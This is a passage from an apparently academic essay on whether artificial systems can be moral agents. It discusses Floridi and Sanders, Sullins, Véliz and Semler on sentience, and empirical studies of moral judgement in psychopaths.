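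They define good and bad conduct with a *threshold function*. The function *f* takes the values of all the observables and returns a single value, and people agree in advance on a tolerance, *t*. An agent is morally good if it always keeps *f* at or below *t*, and morally evil if any of its actions takes *f* above *t*.

For an email filter, *f* could be the percentage of messages it misfiles. If *t* is 1 per cent, a filter that misfiles 12 of 2,000 messages has an *f* of 0.6 per cent and is good by this definition, while one that misfiles 30 has an *f* of 1.5 per cent and is evil. For a thermostat that adjusts a ward to suit its patients, *f* could be the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being, each a point in a space with one dimension for each thing the staff measure.

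The moral judgement comes from people, who decide what to measure and how much error to tolerate. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge this about the tolerance. A filter that misplaces 12 advertisements gets the same score as one that misplaces 12 letters from a cancer clinic, unless somebody has set the letters to count for more. The definition also fits people badly, because a single lapse would make almost anyone evil. Floridi and Sanders say that for moral agents in general, thresholds are probably only partly quantifiable and depend on various kinds of consensus.

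### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders call an agent *accountable* for something morally good or evil if the agent is its source. They call the agent *responsible* only if it also had the right intentional states, such as meaning to do it. Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* treats "accountable" and "morally responsible" as equivalent, so his denial that an unconscious machine could be accountable doesn't directly contradict their claim that it could.

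Floridi and Sanders's best example is Oedipus, who did everything he could to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, but did both. They say he is the source of the evil but is not responsible for it. Similarly, a search-and-rescue dog that finds someone under a collapsed building has done something good, even though the dog was playing a game. Parents also judge what small children do before the children are responsible for anything. Floridi and Sanders conclude that reducing all moral evaluation to questions of responsibility is a mistake, which they call a "juridical fallacy".

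They admit that it would be ridiculous to blame a piece of software. Instead, they suggest three measures that parallel the ways societies censure people. We can monitor and modify a faulty agent, disconnect it from the network, or delete it without keeping a backup. Antivirus programs already do much the same when they offer to repair, quarantine or delete infected files. Like raising a river's banks after a flood, these measures prevent further harm without punishing anything.

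The practical case for the distinction is that a responsible person is often hard to find. Teams write software, managers change the requirements, much of the code comes from elsewhere, and programs interact in ways that nobody foresaw. On this account, we can identify and correct the program that caused the harm without first finding someone to blame. This is sensible, and air accident investigators work similarly when they look for the cause of a crash and leave questions of guilt to the courts. But they do the same when the cause is a cracked bolt, so the fact that we can correct a program without blaming it gives us no reason to call it a moral agent. Adaptability does make some difference to the repair, because the fault may lie in what the program has learned since its release.

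Makers may also use this vocabulary to excuse themselves. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, point out that convincing the public that AI models are "agentic" can shift blame from companies and developers to the models. Floridi and Sanders count it as an advantage of their view that we can stop searching for a responsible individual when something evil happens, and companies would probably welcome that. But their definitions don't support the excuse, because a harm can have more than one source, and calling a program accountable for it leaves open who is responsible. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), which uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between people and computers, asks whether a program could change itself so much that its designer was no longer responsible for what it did. The program's accountability alone could not relieve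 the designer of responsibility, so Floridi and Sanders can agree with Johnson that people who release unpredictable software must answer for the risk.

### Sullins's conditions

The philosopher John Sullins builds on this theory but asks for more. According to Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, a robot is a moral agent if it meets three conditions when we view it at a reasonable level of abstraction:

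1. It is autonomous, in the engineer's sense that no other agent directly controls it. A drone that a pilot steers from the ground fails this condition, and a robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own route has some of the autonomy required.
2. Its behaviour is intentional, in the sense that it is complex enough to force us to explain it by a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm.
3. It is in a position of responsibility, in the sense that we can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent. His example is a robot that looks after elderly people and seems to believe that it has a duty to care for them.

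Causing good or harm is therefore not enough to make something a moral agent. Sullins says that bacteria and computer viruses are autonomous but are not responsible moral agents. He has no separate condition of adaptability, so a care robot that stopped learning when it left the factory could still qualify. He also goes further than Floridi and Sanders in holding that robots that meet all three conditions would have rights and responsibilities, even if they were not persons. He thought that no robot then available was a full moral agent, and he compared those used in policing and war to guard dogs, whose owners take most of the blame for what the dogs do.

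Like Floridi and Sanders, Sullins does not require consciousness, and he says that the robot's beliefs may be merely apparent, which makes the third condition easier to meet than it sounds. A psychopathic nurse might feel nothing for his patients but work carefully for thirty years because he likes the salary. His colleagues might well think they can make sense of his conduct only by supposing that he takes his duties seriously. They would be wrong, but he would still meet the condition as they apply it. Psychopaths meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria even more easily, because they act, learn and cause harm, as dogs also do. On either account, a lack of remorse can count against someone only if it shows in behaviour.

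### What complexity adds

Sullins mentions complexity in two of his conditions. The robot's behaviour must be complex enough to make us talk about intentions, and its programming must be complex enough for it to understand its role in caring for a patient. He doesn't say how to measure complexity, or whether it matters for its own sake.

It is doubtful that agency depends on complexity. A hurricane is enormously complex and has no intentions, while Menace is a few hundred matchboxes and meets all three of Floridi and Sanders's criteria at the right level of abstraction. Their theory requires hardly any complexity beyond what the criteria already involve. A system that can change its own state must have at least two states, but even a light switch has two.

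Complexity is meant to indicate, among other things, that a system has goals, and this can be defined directly. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung says that a system has goals in a minimal sense if ascribing goals to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. A bacterium has goals in this sense because it reliably avoids harmful substances, while a pocket calculator does not, however intricate its circuits, because it doesn't keep trying to reach or maintain any condition. The bacterium qualifies because it heads for the same condition from many starting points and returns to it after a disturbance, which a very simple mechanism could also do.

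More demanding abilities probably do need complex machinery. Dung counts long-term planning and acting for reasons among the dimensions of agency, and he expects both to require a fair amount of intelligence. So we should expect any machine that acts for moral reasons to be complex, just as we should expect any aircraft that carries 300 people across the Atlantic to be heavy. But weight doesn't show that a machine can fly, and complexity is at most a sign that other conditions are met. A functionalist who wants a stricter test can name those conditions, as the philosopher Jen Semler has done.

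Complexity isn't a very reliable sign either, because how complex a thing seems depends partly on how little we know about it. If a robot counts as a moral agent because we are *forced* to explain it in terms of intentions, a better diagnostic tool could end its moral agency without altering the robot. Dung avoids this difficulty by treating minimal goals as objective patterns in behaviour that exist even if somebody can also explain the behaviour another way. Sullins could say the same about apparent intentions, but then the pattern would be the condition, and the requirement of being "complex enough" would add nothing.

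### Whether the criteria admit too much

An octopus's tentacles respond to what they touch, move without instructions and adjust to experience. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that they meet the criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability but are not agents. If he is right, the criteria are too weak for agency, let alone moral agency. Similarly, the human immune system reacts to germs, keeps changing between infections and adapts to each one. It also causes both good and harm, since it saves lives but sometimes destroys people's joints.

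One of Floridi and Sanders's examples creates the same problem. SmartPaint is a coating that changes its electrical properties when a structure vibrates in ways that may lead to fractures. They count it as an agent at a level that includes the vibrations and the electrical changes but leaves out how the paint works. Paint that gives warning of a crack in a bridge can save lives, which is a moral good. Their definition therefore makes the paint a moral agent, though they don't say so.

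Floridi and Sanders answer the general worry by saying that most things are not agents at any level. Their example is the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, which nobody needs to regard as accountable. That is true, but tentacles and paint are much more active than the strip. They also accept the consequences, welcoming animals and companies as moral agents and regarding the larger class as an acceptable drawback. They are free to define the term this way, but a class containing Jan, a rescue dog and a coat of paint no longer separates those who can act for moral reasons from those who cannot, and for most people that distinction was the reason for having the term.

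Dung offers a way to keep the low entry standard without that result. He replaces the single threshold with a profile of five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and acting for reasons. He also distinguishes systems that have learned which actions tend to work from systems that represent possible outcomes, value them and choose accordingly. Menace belongs to the first kind, since its beads record which moves have worked and nothing in the boxes represents winning. We can then say that Menace has a little of what Jan has, and exactly what it lacks, without deciding whether it is an agent.

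### Choosing the level to suit

If moral agency depends on a level of abstraction, someone has to choose the level, and people will want different answers. A bank might describe its lending program as an independent agent when a customer complains, but as a tool when a rival copies it. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) argues that there are no natural levels, and that the level at which H and W look alike is too artificial and simple to characterise morality. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also consider the dependence on a chosen level one of the theory's serious problems.

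In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) defend levels of abstraction as a fundamental method of analysis. They hold that the choice of level is not arbitrary, because we can compare levels and rank them by how informative they are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data. They also hold that the right level for defining moral agency must be one at which human beings qualify, because human beings are the standard moral agents.

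The ranking reply is generally good, but here it counts against their view. A level is better or worse for a purpose. One that records only behaviour may be all we need to decide which of several programs to disconnect, but for deciding whether someone did wrong it is bad by any standard on their list, because it cannot distinguish poisoning from confusion. The constraint about human beings doesn't help either. It rules out levels that exclude Jan, but it gives no reason to prefer the level that includes the most machines. Jan would also qualify at a level with observables for beliefs, intentions and reasons, and the machine in the hospital might not.

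### Causing harm and acting wrongly

The most serious objection is that the theory fails to distinguish causing harm from acting wrongly. Like Himma, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri distinguish actions from other behaviour, and they add that only actions can be explained by the agent's reasons. A system that screens job applicants or diagnoses illness can have serious moral effects, but in their view it processes information without understanding justice or harm, so its behaviour does not count as action.

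Floridi and Sanders anticipated objections of this kind. To the objection that machines have no goals, they reply that we could easily add goal-directed behaviour to the criteria and machines would still meet them. To the objection that machines have no intentions, they reply that we have no guaranteed access to anyone's mental states, and that a theory should rest on what we can observe. To the objection that machines are not free, they reply that machines could have chosen differently, since they are non-deterministic and also interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive.

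The reply about goals is fair. The one about intentions proves less than they need, because uncertain access to intentions is still access. Detectives work out whether a nurse meant to kill from what she searched for online, whom she stood to inherit from and what she said afterwards. A level of abstraction could include such evidence, which the hospital camera does not record. The reply about freedom faces a difficulty that Sullins reports from the logician Selmer Bringsjord, whose laboratory programmed a robot called PERI either to hold on to a globe or to drop it, with dropping it standing for something morally bad. Bringsjord argues that PERI could surprise its programmers only if they added a random element, and that chance, not the robot, would then determine what happened to the globe. Drawing beads from a matchbox is unpredictable in the same way. Sullins answers that human beings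 may lack such freedom too. That is a reason not to demand freedom of machines, but it does not make randomness a kind of freedom.

Floridi and Sanders also argue that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would count humans as moral agents even if they were zombies without feelings or intentions, because they would still increase or reduce welfare. But droughts reduce welfare too, and a consequentialist can regret a drought without thinking it did anything wrong. Floridi and Sanders' example of parents is better, because people do evaluate the conduct of children who are not yet responsible. But a father who tells his daughter it was unkind to hide her brother's shoes is giving her a reason and hoping she will learn to act on similar reasons, which is not how we correct an email filter.

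In his later work, Floridi treats AI as a new kind of agency, able to act effectively without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning, according to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the Moritz College of Law's notice for one of his lectures. Wong (2025) objects that much of the literature, including Floridi's work, assumes that artificial systems can act and does not ask how that would be possible.

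An alternative is to accept that action requires understanding and to test machines for it. Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a Moral Turing Test, in which a machine counts as a moral agent if people who discuss morality with it cannot distinguish it from a human more often than chance. Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, expected computers to have trouble with such a test because they process data without grasping what the data mean, which he thought might require having a body and living in the world. Chatbots now discuss moral problems fluently, so the test looks much easier than it did when he wrote in 2004, but his point about meaning does not depend on whether they pass. A chatbot will give a reason if someone asks why it refused a request, but a transcript cannot establish whether that reason influenced the refusal.

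## Whether a moral agent must be able to feel

Carissa Véliz argues that a machine without feelings could not be a moral agent, even if its stated reasons influenced its actions. Jen Semler, whose doctoral thesis Véliz supervised, argues that such a machine could be one.

A hypothetical robot changes dressings on a burns ward. It has never felt pain, or anything else, but it knows that removing a dressing hurts, that patients badly want such pain to stop, and that hurting people without good reason is wrong. One morning it is behind schedule, but it waits twenty minutes for a patient's painkiller to take effect before it starts. When a nurse asks why, it answers that the patient would otherwise have suffered for no good reason. On Semler's view, the robot could be acting for a moral reason, while on Véliz's view it could not, because it does not understand what it is sparing the patient.

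### Véliz's moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no subjective experience. It cries at sad films but feels no sadness. Philosophers use zombies to argue that consciousness is something beyond the physical body. Véliz (2021) uses them in *Moral zombies* to ask what morality requires. A moral zombie would behave exactly as human moral agents do, giving to charity and sometimes betraying its friends, but it would feel no pity or guilt.

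Véliz accepts that we can imagine such a creature, and that it could do a great deal of good or harm. So can a hurricane. What she denies is that we can coherently think of the zombie as a moral agent. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must govern itself and answer to others for what it does, and it can do neither unless it responds to moral reasons.
2. To respond to moral reasons, it must understand what it means to harm or help someone, and it must care.
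3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can understand this and care about it.
4. A being without sentience therefore cannot be a moral agent.

She reaches the first premise partly by examining eight meanings of "autonomy" that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguished. She rejects six of them as tests of moral agency. One of these is managing without help, which a tornado also does. That leaves self-governance and responsiveness to reasons, and she thinks the first depends on the second.

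The third premise is the controversial one. Véliz supports it by calling sentience the foundation of an "internal moral lab". Someone considering an act imagines its results and flinches at the memory of pain or smiles at the thought of a friend's pleasure. From these reactions she learns what the act would mean to other people, and they also move her to act or hold back. Nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain, since a man can sympathise with a woman in labour. Véliz holds that some sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough. A being with no such sense could have "values" only as items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance.

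Himma required consciousness, but Véliz requires sentience in particular, and she adds that moral emotions such as guilt may be necessary too. She also concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are the same category. Moor thought roboticists might build an explicit ethical agent without feelings, which would be impossible if Véliz is right.

One of her examples is a robot that offers to carry a heavy bag for someone. She says the person's aching arms only trigger an instruction in the robot and don't give it a reason to act, because it has no desires and does not know what aching arms feel like. Similarly, a killer robot cannot reflect on its work and become a pacifist, and an algorithm that finds poor people to buy worthless college courses cannot quit in disgust.

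These machines feel nothing and cannot question their goals. The second shortcoming would be enough to explain why they are not moral agents. An insect that felt pain but followed a fixed routine would not be acting for moral reasons either. And a machine might be able to question its goals without feeling anything. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that an AI system would have ethics of its own, rather than its designers', if it could derive moral principles by its own reasoning, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Feeling is not among these conditions, though Lu leaves open whether full moral agency or responsibility would require consciousness.

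Véliz gives a better example. A moral zombie is standing on a woman's foot. She tells it that it is hurting her and asks it to move, and it moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to her reason, because it has never felt pain. Yet it behaves just as a person would. It would apologise more if it had broken her toe, and it would stay where it was if she were only rehearsing a line from a play. Its behaviour therefore depends on whether it is hurting her. If it fails to respond to her reason, the failure must lie in how it grasps the reason, not in its conduct.

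For the same reason, another of Véliz's arguments does not apply to zombies. She argues that programmers can give an algorithm only proxies for moral reasons. An algorithm told never to make people cry, for example, would refuse to vaccinate a child. Programmers could add an exception for vaccination, but new situations would always require more exceptions. This is a good reason to distrust a machine that follows a list of rules, but a zombie would vaccinate the child.

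### Acting without experience

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines that engineers ask philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She argues that the robot could still have the four capacities that a lack of consciousness is most likely to rule out: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

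She does require what philosophers call access consciousness. A state is conscious in this sense if its content is available to other mental systems, such as memory and reasoning. A zombie has access consciousness, and so does the robot on the burns ward if its information about the painkiller can affect both its plans and its answer to the nurse.

Like Johnson, Semler starts from the standard view that beliefs, desires and intentions cause intentional actions, but she argues that none of these states has to involve experience. A traveller's belief that Switzerland is a country leads her to take her passport to Zurich, but having that belief does not feel like anything. The leading theories explain belief through internal representations, patterns of behaviour, or causal connections with other states, without reference to feelings. An intention can be just a plan. So the robot could believe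 that the drug needs twenty more minutes, and intend to wait, without feeling anything.

Desires are harder to attribute to a being that cannot feel, because some theories tie them to pleasure. Semler replies that if getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure is separate from the desire. This reply is inadequate, because a theory could define a desire as a disposition to feel pleasure on getting something, and a being that cannot feel pleasure has no such disposition. Her examples support her better. In one, a teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard just reaches for it, without any feeling of wanting.

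But the traveller and the teacher are conscious people who have some mental states without feeling them. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers mentions the view that only a conscious being can have desires, even unconscious ones. He regards this view as contestable, but Semler's examples don't rule it out, so she has to rely on the theories of belief and desire to reject it.

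### The concept of wrongness

Toddlers can act but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Semler thinks that having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, and that this may be quite demanding. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. To be a moral agent, a robot would also need to tell moral rules from conventional ones.

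Many concepts don't depend on experience. A person who has never touched sandpaper can know what it is and that it is rough. Semler says that the concept of pain likewise has a third-person side, which we use when somebody else is in pain. The robot knows that people in pain want it to end, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. It lacks only the knowledge of how pain feels, and Semler thinks it can work out its obligations without that.

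Raffaele Rodogno thinks such a robot would not fully grasp what "wrong" means. As Semler reports his argument, using the concept correctly requires fully understanding when certain emotions are appropriate. Rodogno compares a being without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of light from whatever she touches. She can make most of the inferences about red that sighted people make, but she cannot grasp why some colours make people feel calm or happy, because that depends on how the colours look.

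Rodogno requires more than Véliz's minimum. Someone who had felt pain and pleasure but never guilt or indignation would have the experience Véliz considers indispensable, but would not satisfy Rodogno. This difference matters for the test case because psychopaths are sentient but lack guilt.

Semler makes three replies to Rodogno:

- **The standard is too high.** In a well-known thought experiment, a scientist called Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns anything when she first sees red, but they take for granted that she already had the concept.
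- **The blind woman can make the missing inferences.** She can learn that blue calms people, and she can study what happens in their brains. She might even work out that red suggests anger because people associate it with blood and fire.
- **Nobody has shown that a being without moral emotions would misuse the word "wrong".** A zombie would use it exactly as we do.

Rodogno also argues that children need emotions to acquire the concept. Semler agrees that emotions are important in human moral learning, but thinks another kind of being could learn from examples or definitions.

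Her replies work for red, but pain may be different. People don't stop at a red light because of how red looks, but how pain feels is arguably the main reason not to cause it. The robot therefore lacks something more important than the blind woman does. Semler's best answer comes from the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that it matters that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, but not exactly what the hurt feels like. The robot can find this out by asking the patient to rate his pain and by learning that he would rather miss lunch than have the dressing changed without the drug. It would then know how bad the pain is for him, but it still would not know what makes the pain bad.

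### Responding to moral reasons

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts, all of which the robot could have:

1. *Sensitivity to moral considerations.* The robot notices that the patient is not yet numb, and that this is morally relevant. People often notice such things through their feelings, but they can also learn of them from a written report.
2. *Recognising moral reasons as reasons.* The robot counts the patient's pain against starting now. This goes beyond noticing. Semler's example is a man whose quickest way home would injure a bystander. He could see that the injury is morally relevant and still not treat it as a reason to go the long way round.
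3. *Regulative control.* The robot adjusts its decision to the reasons, and would have decided differently if they had been different. If the patient were bleeding heavily under the dressing, it would not wait.

Véliz objects that an agent must also *feel* the pull of a reason. Semler answers that this describes how people usually respond to reasons, not what responding to them requires. People sometimes reason their way to a decision without feeling drawn to it, and sometimes they have to act against their feelings. Semler thinks that if we discovered that no feelings had influenced a woman's long series of careful moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

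This example is persuasive, but it has the same limitation as those of the traveller and the teacher. The woman knows what pain is, and her past experience may inform her judgement even when she feels nothing. Semler also cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who claims that robot weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they do not feel fear or frustration. That would be a reason to prefer their conduct, but not to think that they act for moral reasons, since an object can lack fear and frustration without acting for any reason at all.

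### Moral understanding

Someone could respond to moral reasons by looking them up in a rulebook, without understanding why they are reasons. Semler therefore adds moral understanding as a fourth capacity. She adopts an account by the philosopher Alison Hills, on which understanding why something is the case requires six abilities. Suppose that it would be wrong to remove the patient's dressing now, because the drug has not worked and waiting costs little. To understand why it would be wrong, the robot must be able to:

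1. follow someone else's explanation of why it would be wrong
2. explain in its own words why it would be wrong
3. conclude that it would be wrong, given the facts about the drug and the delay
4. draw a similar conclusion from similar facts, such as that it would be wrong to set a child's broken arm before the anaesthetic works
5. give the right explanation when told only that removing the dressing would be wrong
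6. give the right explanation in the similar case, when told only that setting the arm would be wrong.

These are abilities to reason and explain, and Semler argues that none of them requires experience. The list rules out a robot that has memorised one rule about dressings. But chatbots now give answers of all six kinds, at least in simple cases like these, so a functionalist has to say whether the answers are enough. Semler evidently thinks they are not. Her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, submitted in January 2025, argues that existing AI systems have no mental states and lack moral understanding (Semler, 2025).

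One objection is that moral understanding requires affective empathy. Philosophers have debated this by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. Semler thinks cognitive empathy could supply all the information a moral agent needs. A second objection comes from Paulina Sliwa, who thinks that people can know an act is wrong without being able to explain why, and that experience gives them a fuller grasp of what makes it wrong. Semler points out that Sliwa also allows for other routes to moral understanding, so the robot's understanding could be less rich than ours and still be good enough.

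The hardest objection for Semler is Véliz's claim that an agent needs at least some experience of pleasure and pain. Semler replies that a little experience helps an agent understand less than Véliz thinks. Someone who has only been ordinarily sad cannot conclude that she understands depression. Yet we understand that hurting octopuses is wrong even though we have no idea what their suffering is like, and people who have never been refugees can still see why it matters that somebody is one.

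None of these cases settles whether a moral agent must be able to feel. The woman may understand depression badly, but she might understand it even less if she had never been sad. We can't imagine an octopus's suffering in detail, but we believe it is bad in roughly the way ours is, and we know from experience what that means. Semler acknowledges that the people in her examples are conscious and lack only particular experiences, whereas the robot lacks experience altogether. She also accepts that her claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

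### What a defender of sentience must still explain

Semler offers a bold and a cautious version of her conclusion. The bold version is that a robot with all four capacities would be a moral agent. The cautious version is that she has shifted the burden of proof to those who say consciousness is necessary, without showing that it is unnecessary. Her arguments support only the cautious version, and even that is slightly too strong, because every undisputed moral agent so far has been sentient, which gives Véliz some evidence. That evidence isn't strong, though, since they have all been human too.

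Semler asks defenders of sentience to explain two things. The first is why knowing that pain is bad is not enough. Véliz has the beginnings of an answer. A man with no sense of humour might learn which jokes are funny, predict when an audience will laugh, and explain how a punchline works, but most people would still say that he didn't get the joke. A robot may likewise know that pain is bad without getting what is bad about it. But the man could still run a good comedy festival, so Véliz needs to show why a moral agent has to get what is bad about pain in order to act on the fact that it is bad.

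It is also unclear why having felt a little pain would help anyone understand the parts of morality that aren't about pain. Having had a toothache, for example, doesn't obviously help anyone see why it is wrong to read a friend's diary even if she never finds out, or to rig an election even if every voter is happy with the result.

Véliz writes that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires experiential knowledge of pain. People who do not feel pain present a further difficulty for this view. Chalmers describes Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and has little or no experience of suffering, fear, anxiety or sadness, but has plenty of pleasant experiences. If Véliz is right, a person who had never suffered could not understand why it is wrong to hurt people, which is hard to believe. If feeling pleasure alone is enough, a being can understand what is bad about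 pain without having felt any, and Véliz would have to explain what pleasure contributes that knowledge cannot.

Véliz's most promising reply appeals to moral motivation. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move us to act morally unless we also have sentiments or passions. On this view, the robot could know everything about the patient's pain and still be indifferent to it. Semler replies that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure, and that Kantians think we can do our duty regardless of our feelings. The first point doesn't address Véliz's claim, because a feeling may move a father to run to his crying daughter even though he isn't seeking pleasure. Kant himself may not support the second point, because Chalmers quotes a lecture in which Kant suggested that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would perceive everything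 and be moved by nothing.

Chalmers has a more direct reply to Hume. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who consciously perceive, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain or anything else good or bad. He thinks they could still pursue science or help those around them, because they judge these things important. He notes that neuroscientists distinguish *wanting* something from *liking* it and argue that either can occur without the other. This supports the idea that motivation is possible without pleasure, although the findings come from creatures that have systems for both wanting and liking.

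Chalmers argues that it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan, which is a claim about moral status. He doesn't ask whether Vulcans are moral agents. But if they could be moved to help others because they judged it important, Véliz would be wrong that moral agency requires sentience, though Himma could still be right that it requires consciousness. Semler needs a stronger claim, because her robot isn't conscious at all. Chalmers is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that even zombies could have desires of this kind.

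The philosopher Declan Smithies disagrees with Chalmers, arguing that without pleasant or unpleasant feelings, a being has no good reason to act. He cites Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear music or news. If the robot avoids hurting people the way this man turns on radios, it has a harmless habit rather than a moral reason. Chalmers answers that Vulcans differ from the man because they judge their goals to be worth pursuing. Smithies replies that this judgement itself needs justification. Chalmers points out that beliefs about mathematics also need justification, yet few people conclude that they must rest on feelings.

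So the robot is better placed than the man with the radios if it waits because it judges that the patient's pain matters, and would stop waiting if that judgement changed. Véliz would say that a being without feelings cannot really make that judgement and can only store the sentence that expresses it, but she has not yet shown this. The robot uses the judgement to weigh the patient's pain against the delay, to explain itself to the nurse and to decide new cases, which is much of what people do with theirs.

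The remaining question is whether an agent that can't feel could be answerable for what it does. Semler imagines a zombie that has injured someone. It knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. She doesn't see why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. Véliz, like Sparrow, thinks nobody can really punish a robot, and she worries that blaming algorithms will let their designers escape blame. Neither point shows that the robot could never be responsible. Semler accepts that some responses would be out of place, such as praise meant to make the robot happy, but thinks it could still deserve the praise.

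The victim in Semler's example gets an admission, an explanation and some money, but she cannot get remorse. Semler concedes that her argument won't convince people who hold theories of responsibility that give emotions a central place, such as those of P. F. Strawson and David Shoemaker. People who think a wrongdoer owes his victim remorse as well as repair have a reason to require that a moral agent be able to feel, and none of Semler's four capacities addresses that reason.

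Semler thinks that feeling would matter in other ways. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), she argues that people should sometimes prefer a human decision-maker even to a machine that is a genuine moral agent, especially where relationships or certain forms of responsibility are involved. For example, a family deciding whether to end a patient's treatment might reasonably want to talk to a doctor who can feel sorry for them, even if a machine's advice is just as good.

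## What studies show about moral judgement in psychopaths

Philosophers who write about psychopaths usually have in mind someone who knows moral rules but feels nothing when he breaks them. He would be the closest human counterpart to Semler's robot, although he is conscious and the robot is not. Psychologists have examined both parts of this description by asking offenders to judge wrongdoing and measuring how they respond to other people's pain. Most of the studies are small, and their results often conflict.

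### Blair's playground stories

In the best-known experiment, published in 1995, Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders of similar IQ, all men in British secure hospitals. Each man heard eight short stories about children at school. Half described moral violations, such as hitting, and half described conventional ones, such as talking in class. Blair asked whether each act was permissible, and then whether it would be permissible if the teacher allowed it.

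The question about the teacher is the decisive test, and the philosopher Neil Levy notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three can pass it. The ordinary offenders in Blair's study also distinguished the two kinds of act, but the psychopaths did not.

According to *Psychopaths and blame*, the psychopaths tended to deny that any transgression was acceptable, no matter who permitted it. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, also report that adult psychopaths judged most of the acts they were asked about to be forbidden. Some later writers commonly describe the opposite mistake, saying that the psychopaths treated moral rules as mere conventions, as if hitting would be fine once the teacher allowed it. Blair's theory had predicted that result, which may be why so many people remember it that way.

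The men's answers are some evidence that they had a poor grasp of the distinction, but not much. A man who thought hitting was wrong only because of a rule should have said it was fine once the teacher lifted the rule, but these men said every act was still wrong. Blair suggested that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules, and "always wrong" is a safe answer for anyone hoping to be released. If so, their answers show how they wished to appear and very little about what they understood. Still, a man with a firm grasp of the distinction might have realised that it looks odd to condemn a child for talking when the teacher has invited her to talk.

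Blair also found that, when asked why an act was wrong, the psychopaths mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other offenders did. This finding is harder to explain by a wish to impress, because mentioning the victim would have made a good impression. It may not have occurred to them to do so.

A study of twenty men is limited evidence, and Cima and colleagues raise two further doubts. The stories were written for children, so nobody knows how adult psychopaths would do with stories written for adults. Young offenders with psychopathic traits had also shown the reverse bias, judging most acts permissible. It is hard to see why the same lack of emotion would make teenagers lenient and adults strict. A researcher writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a milder pattern in young offenders with psychopathic traits, who could tell moral rules from social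 ones but considered moral violations less serious than other adolescents did.

### A version that is harder to fake

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove the incentive for participants to look good. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, as well as healthy people outside prison. They gave participants a list of acts, told them that people consider half of the acts wrong even when no rule forbids them, and asked which ones.

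With this forced choice, Blair's safe answer scores no better than chance, because a prisoner who calls every act morally wrong gets half of them right. To do better, he has to know which acts other people regard as moral wrongs.

The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they performed, but IQ and some individual facets of psychopathy did. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

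That conclusion is suitably cautious, and the data don't support a stronger one. Prisoners are asked which acts society puts in the moral category, and a prisoner could get every item right by learning the answers as social customs, without seeing anything bad about hurting people. The facet scores also matter more than the total score for the dispute about moral agency, because half of the total reflects things like impulsiveness and a criminal record. To find out whether people without remorse can recognise moral wrongs, philosophers need the result for the affective facet on its own.

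### Killing one person to save several

Other researchers have used dilemmas. In the most familiar one, a runaway train is about to kill five people. In the *switch* version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the *footbridge* version, he can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people find it more acceptable to flip the switch than to push the man, though both acts kill one person and save five. Psychologists call pushing the man a *personal* harm because it involves direct physical contact, and they call flipping the switch an *impersonal* one.

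A popular explanation is that people have an emotional aversion to harming someone with their own hands. If so, psychopaths should have less of this aversion and be more willing to push. This would match patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in social emotions, who endorse personal harms for the greater good more often than other people do.

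Cima and colleagues tested this prediction in the Netherlands. They gave 7 impersonal and 14 personal dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders from the same forensic hospital and 35 healthy men. For each dilemma, the men answered yes or no when asked if they would do the act. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones. They did not differ significantly on either kind, and the psychopaths were no more willing than the others to push the man.

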